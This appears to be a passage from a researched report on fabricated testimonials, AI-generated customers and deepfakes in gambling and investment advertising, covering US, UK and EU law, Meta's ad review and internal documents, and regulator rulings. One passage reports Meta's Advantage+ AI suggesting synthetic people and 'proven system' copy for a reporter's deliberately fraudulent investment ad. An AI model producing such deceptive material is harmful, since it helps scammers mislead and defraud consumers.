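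The ban also covers fake celebrity testimonials, including those that use a celebrity's likeness, so it applies to deepfakes. Mark Cuban, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, told the FTC that he had received more than 100 emails from people who bought fake products because of misused images of him and his co-stars. A deepfake of one co-star, Kevin O'Leary, promoted a trading bot to Canadians.

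### What a seller must have known

A business breaks the rule if it creates a fake testimonial, regardless of what it knew, or if it spreads one about its own products that it knew or should have known was false.

To win a civil penalty, the FTC must also prove that the defendant knew the conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. It does not need this proof to recover customers' losses under the rule. This matters because in 2021 the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, ended the agency's usual way of winning refunds in court. Without a rule to enforce, the FTC must first win its own administrative case and then sue for the money.

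According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the “Fake Review” Rule*, a business that only hosts reviews is not liable for false ones it neither wrote nor bought, and it does not have to investigate them. If it uses one in its advertising, the review becomes a testimonial and the business can be liable. The exemption would not help whoever built the FriendlyDealer app pages, because the reviews came with the kit.

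The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. It did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left officials without the October 2025 inflation figure, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Courts decide how to count violations and can set far lower amounts. The maximum for the Quantum AI page would be about $3.7 million if a court counted each of its 69 reviews as a violation, or $53,088 if it counted the whole page as one.

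### Enforcement so far

The FTC was slow to use the rule. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reported only one case alleging a breach by December 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect. The defendant, Growth Cave, sold business opportunities with what the FTC called false earnings claims, and some of its testimonials came from employees who did not disclose that they worked there. The case is the closest the FTC has come to addressing fake winners, since Growth Cave was selling a way to make money.

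That month the agency also wrote to ten companies about possible breaches. The FTC's template, *Warning Letter* (2025), attaches the full text of the rule and asks for a plan to comply within five business days. A company that continues the same conduct after receiving the letter would struggle to persuade a court that it did not know the law.

Two stronger cases followed in 2026. TruHeight sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, and some of its positive reviews came from its own employees. The FTC alleged that it had also paid a vendor for fake automated profiles to post reviews. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals will pay only $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest. The order also bars them from misrepresenting whether a reviewer exists, as the FTC announced.

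In the other case, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company accused of setting up thousands of listings for home-repair firms that did not exist. It allegedly posted five-star reviews from made-up customers to dilute the one-star reviews from real ones. The FTC referred the case for civil penalties, and the complaint alleges violations of the reviews rule and of broader bans on deception. The government has not alleged that AI wrote any of the reviews.

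More recently, a court temporarily halted a company that promised to stop sextortion, or blackmail over intimate images. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) lists deceptive review practices among the allegations. None of these defendants was a bookmaker, a casino affiliate or a trading platform.

The FTC has meanwhile retreated from action against the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews or testimonials because subscribers could use it to produce false ones. It set that order aside on the day it announced the warning letters. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed the case in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan and concluded that the original complaint did not meet legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.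 The reversal does not change the liability of people who publish fake reviews.

### Paid endorsements and honest but misleading customers

The reviews rule mostly deals with falsehood. For paid endorsements, the FTC relies on its Endorsement Guides, last revised in June 2023. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement and that the audience would not expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), that can be a business, family or personal relationship. An affiliate who receives a share of customers' losses clearly has such a connection.

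The Guides are not regulations, so breaking them does not by itself lead to a fine. The FTC has to show that the ad was unfair or deceptive under its general statute. The Guides also cover some conduct that the reviews rule misses. In one example, a headphone review site ranks products higher because their sellers have a relationship with it, which the FTC considers misleading. The same reasoning would apply to the casino rankings on sites such as Clickout's. The reviews rule covers a supposedly independent site only if the seller controls, owns or operates it, and a casino does not normally own its affiliates' sites.

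The Guides also cover testimonials from the 32 people who received five correct tips in a row. These people exist and their testimonials would be true, so the seller would not have misrepresented their experience. But according to the FTC, unrepresentative testimonials may mislead unless the seller also explains what customers can generally expect. To be honest, the seller would have to add that 992 of the 1,024 recipients were sent at least one losing tip.

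Virtual influencers have counted as endorsers since the 2023 revision of the FTC's Endorsement Guides. The National Law Review notes that no FTC rule expressly requires them to disclose that they are not human, although failing to do so can be deceptive if it would mislead people. If 1win had paid for its logo to appear on the AI-generated Instagram models, the payment would have had to be disclosed even if followers knew the models were synthetic.

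### Britain and the European Union

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added fake reviews to Britain's list of practices that are always unfair. The ban took effect on 6 April 2025 and covers reviews that falsely claim to be based on a person's genuine experience, including any by invented customers, however the seller produced them. Traders may not submit or commission such reviews, and those who publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

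The British advertising code is more useful against a single suspicious testimonial, because it puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. Unless a testimonial is obviously fictitious, marketers must hold documentary evidence that it is genuine and contact details for the person who gave it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) never had to decide whether William, the indebted husband in the 888 casino ad, was real, but it could have asked 888 for this evidence and his contact details. The ASA cannot fine advertisers and depends mainly on publicity, on media companies refusing the ads, and on referrals to bodies with legal powers.

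The EU has expressly banned false consumer reviews since May 2022, when an update to its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect. A trader may not promote a product by submitting false reviews or endorsements, or by commissioning someone else to submit them. National authorities enforce the ban. When they act together against a breach affecting several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries.

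These bans apply whether or not AI was used, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of AI generators already on the market more time to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their output. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

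The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An altered clip of Giorgia Meloni promoting an investment qualifies. A generated customer who looks like nobody in particular is harder to classify, because a lawyer could argue that the figure does not resemble an existing person. The definition does not cover written testimonials, and the Act's separate duty to label AI-written text concerns text on matters of public interest.

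### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law works almost the other way round. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Anyone who produces an ad that they know contains a "synthetic performer" must conspicuously disclose this. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is not recognisable as any identifiable real performer. The generated stranger who supposedly made "$80,000 in just one week" fits the definition. A deepfake of Elon Musk seems to fall outside it, though other laws protect people's likenesses.

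The law exempts audio-only ads and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words. It does not apply to the media companies that carry the ads. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small compared with the cost of a national advertising campaign. Like the EU's labelling duty, the law applies to truthful ads as well as false ones.

### Testimonials for investments

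In 1961, the SEC banned American investment advisers from using client testimonials in advertising, partly because an adviser would naturally choose the happiest clients. Its current marketing rule, which advisers have had to follow since November 2022, allows testimonials, but the ad must make clear whether the speaker is a client, whether the adviser paid them and what conflicts of interest they have. The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the testimonial complies with the rule.

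In September 2024, nine registered advisers agreed to pay a combined $1.24 million to settle SEC charges over untrue or unsupported claims, or over testimonials, endorsements and ratings that lacked the required disclosures. The marketing rule does not cover a chat group run by someone who only pretends to be an adviser, so in cases such as Morocoin the SEC uses general bans on fraud, which apply to everyone.

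Britain has a broader prohibition. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody acting in the course of business may invite people to invest unless the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised them, an authorised firm has approved the message, or an exemption applies. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and customers may be able to get their money back. Since October 2023 the ban has also covered promotions of most cryptocurrency. It applies to messages from abroad that can have an effect in Britain, so someone in Cambodia posing as a professor on WhatsApp commits an offence by sending an unapproved investment offer to a person in Leeds. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the supposed winners in the chat are fake.

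The ASA runs an alert system for scam ads. Members of the public report scam ads they see online, and the ASA passes the details to participating platforms and advertising networks so that they can remove the ads and block similar ones. In 2025 it linked ten alerts to deepfake investment ads. That figure is a poor measure of the scale of the problem, because an alert depends on somebody noticing and reporting an ad, and the same video can appear under many accounts.

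### How the rules apply to three invented cases

Suppose a licensed bookmaker shows the same video in London, Dublin and New York, in which an AI-generated man called Gary says he turned £5 into £2,000. Suppose also that a human affiliate films himself appearing to win £5,000 on a dummy site and posts the clip with his referral link. Finally, suppose an unidentified scam group in an unknown country fills a chat with AI-generated investors who praise a fake trading platform.

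| Duty | Bookmaker with "Gary" | Affiliate with a staged win | Foreign scam group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not invent customers or their experiences | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Label AI-made people | Applies in New York and perhaps in the EU | Does not apply, because he is real | May apply, but the group will ignore it |
| Disclose payment for a recommendation | Gary has no payment to disclose | Applies to his commission | May apply, but the group will ignore it |
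| Whom a regulator can pursue | The bookmaker | The affiliate, if identified, and often the bookmaker | Usually nobody within reach |

The bookmaker could satisfy New York by adding a prominent "AI-generated performer" caption, but the caption would describe only the face. If viewers still believed that a customer had won £2,000, the ad would break the FTC's rule and the British and European bans on misleading consumers. The bookmaker would also have no customer contact details to show the ASA. A caption reading "Gary is not a real customer and this win did not happen" would be safer, but it would remove the social proof that Gary was created to provide. The bookmaker could instead find a real winner and have an AI actor speak for them, which the FTC allows if the story is accurate, but New York would still require the label.

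AI labels are irrelevant to the affiliate. He has to make clear that he is advertising, and under the Endorsement Guides he should disclose his commission. Writing "#ad" at the start of the post might settle that, but the win would still be false. He sells marketing services, so he probably counts as a business under the FTC's rule and would be directly liable for creating a testimonial that misrepresents his own experience. The bookmaker is liable too if it caused the clip to spread and should have known that it was false. A licensed bookmaker would struggle to plead ignorance, because it can check the affiliate's account to see whether he placed the bet. In Britain the ASA could hold the bookmaker responsible even if it did not know, as it did with 888, and gambling regulators can also make a bookmaker's licence depend on how its affiliates behave.

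The scam group breaks more laws than either of them. The FTC can act against foreign deception that foreseeably injures people in the United States, and Britain's financial promotions ban also covers messages from overseas. Regulators still have to find a person to sue and money to seize, and the SEC may struggle to collect the judgment it has already won against one of the Morocoin clubs. New York's $1,000 penalty would be tiny compared with the millions that the SEC says the Morocoin scheme took.

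A label disclosing the use of AI actors would also ruin a scam, because the scam group has nothing to offer except the impression that others are getting rich. A bookmaker could use the same label and still have a lawful product to sell. If honest advertisers label their AI actors and criminals do not, some viewers may assume that unlabelled people are real, much as warnings on some fake news posts can make those without warnings seem more credible.

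Regulators can more easily find the company that sold the group its ad space than the group itself. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on updating a separate rule, which bans impersonating businesses and government bodies, to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams.

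## Meta's rules against scam and gambling ads

Facebook and Instagram carried many of the ads that used fake winners, including the Quantum AI videos. Meta, which owns both, bans scam ads and requires casinos to get its permission before advertising. It also earns money from every ad that gets past its checks, and in late 2025 Reuters published internal documents in which Meta estimated that revenue.

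### How Meta reviews an ad

Software does most of Meta's ad review. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says the review starts before an ad runs and usually takes no more than 24 hours. It can cover the ad's text, images, video and target audience, as well as the page behind the link. Meta can review the ad again once it is running, and can restrict the advertiser's account. Meta warns that its review may miss violations. Advertisers can appeal a rejection, or edit the ad and resubmit it. Resubmission helps honest firms correct mistakes, but it also lets scammers learn by trial and error what the software accepts.

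For gambling and investment ads, Meta also asks who the advertiser is and whether they have a licence. None of these checks can establish whether the happy customer in a video is real.

### Which advertisers need a licence

Meta's *Online Gambling and Games* requires advertisers to show that their gambling is licensed by a regulator or otherwise lawful everywhere they want to advertise. They may not target people under 18 or in 19 countries and territories, including India, Singapore and Cambodia. Affiliates also need authorisation, because Meta requires it for any ad that leads to a page promoting online gambling, even if nobody can bet there. According to a Facebook statement on the Gambling Commission's website, British operators also face a case-by-case legal review and must make extra contractual commitments.

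The unregulated casinos behind FriendlyDealer probably could not have met these conditions. Meta lets firms without a gambling licence advertise casino-style games to adults in most countries if the games pay out nothing of value. An advertiser could pass off a real casino as one of these games, though this is only a guess at how such ads got through.

Meta's *Financial and Insurance Products and Services* now requires financial advertisers to verify their identity and prove that they hold any legally required authorisation. An earlier version said only that Meta "may" ask them to verify their identity. The rules are strictest for ads shown in the United States, where only verified brokers and licensed advisers may promote investments. Their ads may not invite people to send a direct message. Clubs like those in the Morocoin case dealt with their members through such messages.

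| Where people see the ad | Who must verify | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone promoting investments | That they are an accredited broker or licensed adviser |
| Britain | Advertisers of financial products | Authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority |
| Australia | Advertisers of financial products | Who pays for the ad, who benefits, and a licence number |
| India | Advertisers of securities and investments | Registration with the market regulator, or their identity if exempt |
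| Thailand | Advertisers that meet Meta's risk criteria | Who pays for the ad and who benefits |

Instagram's help pages set out the British requirement, and Reuters' *Meta tightens ad rules to curb financial scams aimed at Australians* (2024) covers the Australian one. Meta added the Indian and Thai requirements in 2025, through its *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025) and Hyde-Carter's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (2025).

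Some of Meta's conditions are easier to meet than they look. Firms that advertise cryptocurrency trading need written permission and a licence or registration. For the United States, Meta's list of acceptable documents has included federal registration as a money services business, which OPCOPRO cited to look legitimate. Meta also exempts ads for news articles from its financial checks, and the people behind Nomani disguised their ads as local news.

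### Matching famous faces

*Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (Meta, 2024) describes how Meta uses facial recognition against ads that misuse celebrities' images. If Meta's systems flag an ad as a suspected scam that features a public figure, they compare the face in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. Meta blocks the ad if the faces match and it determines that the ad is a scam. A match alone is not enough because celebrities appear in many legitimate ads. Meta says it deletes the facial data after the comparison.

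Public figures in Britain and the EU have to opt in to Meta's face matching, while Meta has enrolled others automatically and let them opt out. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that the system covers more than 500,000 people. In Meta's tests, expanding it more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads Meta detected and removed. User reports of such ads per ad view fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, but Meta had also introduced other measures, so the drop cannot be attributed to face matching alone.

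The method suits lip-synced videos because they still show the real person's face. It cannot help with an invented person who claims to have made "$80,000 in just one week", because that person has no profile picture to match. If celebrity ads become harder to run, scammers can switch to invented people.

### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

The documents came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, among others. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, published by the Pulitzer Prizes, reprints the Pulitzer-winning articles with replies from Meta's spokesman Andy Stone, who said the documents presented "a selective view" of the company's approach.

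| What the documents showed | Stone's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true figure was lower |
| Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them | User reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months |
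| In early 2025, the team vetting suspect advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in late 2024, then rose to 16% after it disbanded a special team | The team was always temporary, and Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide |

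The $16 billion includes illegal gambling and banned medical products as well as scams. According to The Media Leader, a trade publication, a Meta representative said that "real scams" might have made up 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024. Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so her estimate comes to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. That is not far below the $7 billion in the documents, so the two figures for scams differ less than the $16 billion suggests.

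### Why 95% certainty is a high bar

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud, according to the documents. At 95% certainty, fraud is 19 times as likely as honesty. If the goal is to minimize average harm, the threshold therefore makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in business.

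An honest shop that depends on Facebook could lose most of its customers overnight. But a fraudster can take many people's savings, so a ratio of 19 is hard to justify if the victims' losses count in full. Meta's accounts include the fraudster's payments for ads but not those losses. Scams do lead to lost trust and fines for Meta. According to one document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to another, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk.

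Few detectors could reach 95% certainty on their own. In the earlier example of 10 million ads, only about 32% of the detector's flags were correct, so a company that required 95% certainty would need more evidence before acting on any flagged ad.

Since 2024, Meta has charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win auctions for ad space. Stone said tests found fewer scam reports and a slight fall in ad revenue. The effect on an advertiser depends on its profit margin. Suppose an advertiser spends $60 on ads to find one paying customer, and the penalty raises this to $90. An affiliate who earns $80 per customer would have to stop, but a Quantum AI scammer who collects $250 at once and more later would carry on, and Meta would earn more from each victim. An honest shop with a small margin that was wrongly suspected might stop advertising before the scammer did.

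According to the documents, Meta blocked small advertisers for financial fraud only after staff had flagged them at least eight times, while some large accounts stayed open with more than 500 strikes.

### A reporter's investment ad

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested these safeguards with ads that asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. He rented ad accounts from resellers, paying $30 or less to set up each one, and told the resellers he intended to break Meta's rules. The resellers got the accounts from large Chinese agencies that had special protection. If Meta's software flags an ad from such an account, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen.

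More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw Horwitz's ads, and more than three dozen made inquiries. He told them that he was a journalist and that the returns were too good to be true. After Reuters showed Meta its findings, the company deleted its directory of approved partners, which had listed two of the three resellers, and said it was reviewing the programme. The resellers' willingness suggests that Horwitz was not their first customer of this kind, though one test does not show how often such ads get through.

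Meta's AI feature Advantage+ also suggested ten variants of the ads. Some included AI-generated people of different ethnicities, and the suggested text included the phrase "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz declined them all. The generated people were not necessarily posing as customers, but they would have appeared in ads for a system that did not exist. A scammer could therefore get synthetic people and a sales pitch from Meta itself.

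### What Meta's removal figures count

Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the total for all of 2025 at over 159 million, with 92% removed before anyone reported them. Thousands of people may see an ad before anyone reports it, so the 92% does not measure how many ads Meta removed before they were widely seen. A rising total could result from better detection or from more scams. The removal totals also cannot be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day in the documents, because that figure counts each time an ad appears on a screen.

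User reports are more informative because they concern ads that got through. Meta says these reports fell by more than half in 15 months, but people may stop reporting if the company doesn't act. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users.

Meta has influenced what outsiders find when they search its Ad Library, a public database of ads. When Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms and celebrity names, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect people from those ads, but ads that used other words were more likely to survive, so the search results would have improved more than the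 platforms did.

### What happened when Taiwan required verification

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers. Taiwan's regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's progress and extended the requirement to all advertisers the following year. Meta's staff wrote that each unverified scam ad would bring a fine of $180,000, and calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Meta complied, and when Horwitz placed his ads, its system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, which also requires verification.

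Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads in such places by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that over a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonated someone fell by 94%. Those declines reflect several measures, because Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and gave citizens a website for reporting fraud. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

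The documents also show that some of the harm moved elsewhere. If a scammer spends $1,000 a day on ads across Taiwan and Malaysia and Taiwan blocks them, Meta's software can spend the whole $1,000 in Malaysia, and Meta loses little revenue. Staff concluded that advertisers who needed verification in only one country would "shift their harm to other countries". A 29% fall in one market is therefore weak evidence about the number of victims worldwide.

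Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. According to the documents, Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although Stone denied that the company had tried to stall regulators. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026) reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would verify more advertisers. EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* reports that the company wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Meta expects the rest to come from low-risk small businesses. The remaining 10% would be about $16 billion on 2024 figures, more than twice what Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads.

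Verification also has limits. A scammer can hijack a verified account, rent one, as Horwitz did, or submit documents forged with AI. A licensed bookmaker could pass every check and still advertise an invented winner.

### Google, TikTok, Telegram and unpaid posts

Google began verifying all its advertisers earlier than Meta. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* says that identity checks cover more than 98% of the ads people see in the EU. In some countries, financial advertisers must also prove that they have a licence. Google's *Introducing New Verification Requirements for Certain Financial Services Advertisers (November 2024)* explains that an outside company, G2RS, checks the evidence and issues a code, which the advertiser uses to apply to Google. Google says its financial checks have helped it block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised ads worldwide.

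Meta staff who reviewed fraudsters' online forums in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business also described TikTok as "stricter". Stricter checks have not stopped every scammer, since Google ads led some victims to OPCOPRO.

Much fabricated social proof never goes through ad review. The sellers of cricket tips could reach their Telegram subscribers without buying an ad, and the members of OPCOPRO's WhatsApp group told their stories in private messages. Unpaid posts on Instagram still have to follow its general rules, such as its rule on deceptive identities, which it enforced against the models in 1win clothes.

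A December 2024 presentation estimated that Meta's users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, on top of the 15 billion scam ads. In one Canadian case, someone took over the Facebook account of an air force recruiter and announced in her name that she had grown rich from cryptocurrency and bought land for a dream home. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account, but it stayed up for over a month. A former army colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others also lost money. The victims already trusted the recruiter, so the scammer didn't need AI or an invented customer.

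### Lawsuits and the European Commission's finding

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops American courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's content, so many plaintiffs suing Meta over scam ads argue that it helped make them. Features like Advantage+ support that argument, but a plaintiff would still have to show that Meta's tools contributed to what made a particular ad fraudulent.

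Judges have ruled for the platforms several times in 2026. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a California judge dismissed a proposed class action over Meta's AI tools because federal securities law barred the state claims. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) covers another dismissal in June, in a suit over scam real estate ads. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Google won under Section 230 in a case over fake cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store, but that the judge allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint.

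Other cases are at an early stage or on appeal:

- MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) describes a consumer group's fight in July against Meta's Section 230 defence.
- Meta raised the same defence in August in a case about fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*.
- Facebook users have asked a federal appeals court to keep their case alive, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).
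- Three Americans who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued in September, claiming that Meta helped to create and target the ads (Kitson (2026), in *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, gives their home states as Florida, Georgia and Illinois).
- A man named Sean Evans sued in November over ads for cryptocurrency investments and for services that falsely offered to recover victims' losses, the subject of Richards (2026), *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*.

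Meta has also argued in court that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

Governments can instead argue that Meta deceived the public about its efforts to stop scams. In October, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue the company over scam ads, after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California. The state alleges that Meta told consumers it had robust tools against scams while refusing to use some of them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The complaint relies partly on Reuters' reporting, and no court has yet ruled on it. The internal documents also mention an SEC investigation into financial scam ads on Meta's platforms, but the agency did not answer Reuters' questions.

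The most advanced official case is the European Commission's. On 3 December 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission singles out AI-made or altered videos and images in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, make it easier to report many scams at once and share warnings with banks.

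Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can now reply in writing. If the final decision goes against Meta, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue.

### Laws that could make platforms pay

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Once the government designates an industry, businesses in it will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with maximum fines of more than A$50 million. At the end of 2025, officials were still consulting on the rules for banks, phone companies and digital platforms.

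In November 2025, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed on new payment rules. Banks would have to refund more fraud victims, and could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Financial advertisers would also have to prove to the largest platforms that they are legally allowed to sell their products.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to tackle fraud in users' posts since March 2025. The Act also contains a duty for the largest services to keep out fraudulent paid ads, but at the end of 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, had not yet issued the code of practice for that duty. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund many victims of fraudulent transfers up to £85,000 each, but the platform that showed the ad pays nothing towards the refund. A British regulator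 found that Meta's services were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

Meta's staff estimated in an internal analysis that laws making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than it earned worldwide in a year from its riskiest scam ads.

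## How gambling regulators have responded

A gambling regulator can fine a licensed bookmaker or revoke its licence, so it can hold the bookmaker responsible for a fake winner that someone else invented. Unlicensed casinos abroad have no licence to lose, so regulators mostly try to make their websites harder to find and to deter people from promoting them. Regulators use warnings, rules and penalties, and readers can easily mistake a warning in a press release for a penalty.

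### Who answers for an affiliate in Britain

The Gambling Commission licenses the bookmakers and casinos that serve customers in Great Britain, but not their affiliates. The law firm Harris Hagan thinks existing law would arguably let the Commission license affiliates too, but believes the Commission does not want to, because holding a relatively small number of operators responsible is much easier.

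The Gambling Commission's *Responsibility for third parties* makes licensees responsible for anyone they hire to carry out part of their licensed business. Their contracts with affiliates must require the affiliate to behave as if the licence conditions applied to it, and to supply information the licensee needs for its reports to the Commission. The licensee must also be able to end the contract promptly if the affiliate breaks an advertising code. A licensee that ignores these requirements risks a financial penalty, the loss of its licence and prosecution.

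The UK Gambling Commission has punished firms for what their partners did. Stewart (2026), in *UKGC and affiliates*, uses the 2020 case of FSB Technology to trace how the Commission came to treat third parties as central to how a company is run. FSB paid £600,000 after failures on gambling websites that other companies ran under its licence. This pressure works only on affiliates who want to keep a licensed client, so it does not reach those who work solely for offshore casinos.

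British gambling ads must also follow the advertising code, which the ASA applies. They may not suggest that gambling can solve money worries, replace a job, bring financial security or offer an escape from personal problems. The story of William, who supposedly paid off his wife's medical debts with one spin, suggested most of these things. Guidance on the code also warns against showing unrealistic winners, such as people who win easily or at the first attempt, and against implying that a free bet or money-back offer removes the risk. A bookmaker can therefore break the code even with a true story about a real customer.

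The ASA's *Keeping gambling advertising responsible and protecting young people* reports that repeated monitoring has found that the overwhelming majority of gambling ads follow the rules. Monitoring public media cannot detect tips sent in private chats.

### Two rulings on AI-made characters

In July 2026, a paid TikTok ad showed an excited young man using a gambling app during the World Cup and offering viewers £30 in free bets if they staked £10. Limay Media, an affiliate, had made him with AI to promote the betting app Midnite. The ASA ruled against the ad in September (Mullan, 2026, *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Midnite Affiliate's TikTok Ad*). Nobody who is or seems to be under 25 may gamble or play a significant role in a British gambling ad (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*).

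The man was AI-generated and had no real age, so the ASA went by his smooth skin, boyish hair and animated manner, and decided that he looked to be in his late teens or early twenties. Limay Media said it had meant him to be an adult, but the ASA said it had seen no evidence of a prompt asking for someone aged 25 or over. Advertisers now have a reason to keep their prompts, although such a prompt would probably not have changed this ruling, because the rule also covers people who only look too young.

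Midnite said it had not approved the ad or hired Limay Media to publish paid social media posts. Limay Media said "an isolated human error" had caused the ad to skip the usual approval by a manager and the client, and that it had removed the ad within hours. Midnite ended the contract, as the Commission's rule requires licensees to be able to do. The ASA told both companies not to repeat the breach. The man in the ad never claimed to have won, so the ASA did not have to decide whether a bookmaker may use testimonials from AI-generated customers.

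In the earlier case, Midnite posted an AI-generated video on its own X account in May 2025. It showed the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech as he left Liverpool, and Midnite labelled it an AI-generated parody. Midnite argued that a joke without odds, offers or links was not an ad. The ASA disagreed because the video carried Midnite's logo, the post included a safer gambling message, and the aim was to promote the brand by going viral. It found the post irresponsible because Alexander-Arnold was likely to appeal strongly to children. The AI label did not change this finding, since children would still recognise him.

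Neither ruling depended on a rule about AI. In the second case, Midnite raised the awkward point that treating a safer gambling message as a sign of advertising might discourage firms from including one.

Regulators also use AI to find ads. The Gambling Commission's *AI powered content marketing sweep to protect children* (2026) announced a check, starting on 11 June, of posts that promote gambling brands through jokes, videos and other entertainment. A week earlier, the body that writes the advertising code had warned firms that they would have to amend or remove posts that broke the rules. Firms that refused could be referred to the Commission. The sweep looked for content that appeals to children, so it would not have targeted a post about an invented middle-aged winner.

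### Making unlicensed sites harder to reach

The Gambling Commission sends cease-and-desist letters to illegal operators and their advertisers. It also asks a site's host and domain registrar to suspend the site. A suspension can last 90 days or much longer, depending on their policies. Whether or not they agree, the Commission asks Google and Bing to remove the site's pages from British search results. The Commission says its staff later check whether the site has come back and may gamble on it to collect evidence.

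Two sets of figures show how much this work has grown. *ICE Barcelona 2026* (Miller, 2026), a speech by one of the Commission's executive directors, covers nine months of 2025, and *UKGC* (Halvorsen, 2026) covers a more recent six months.

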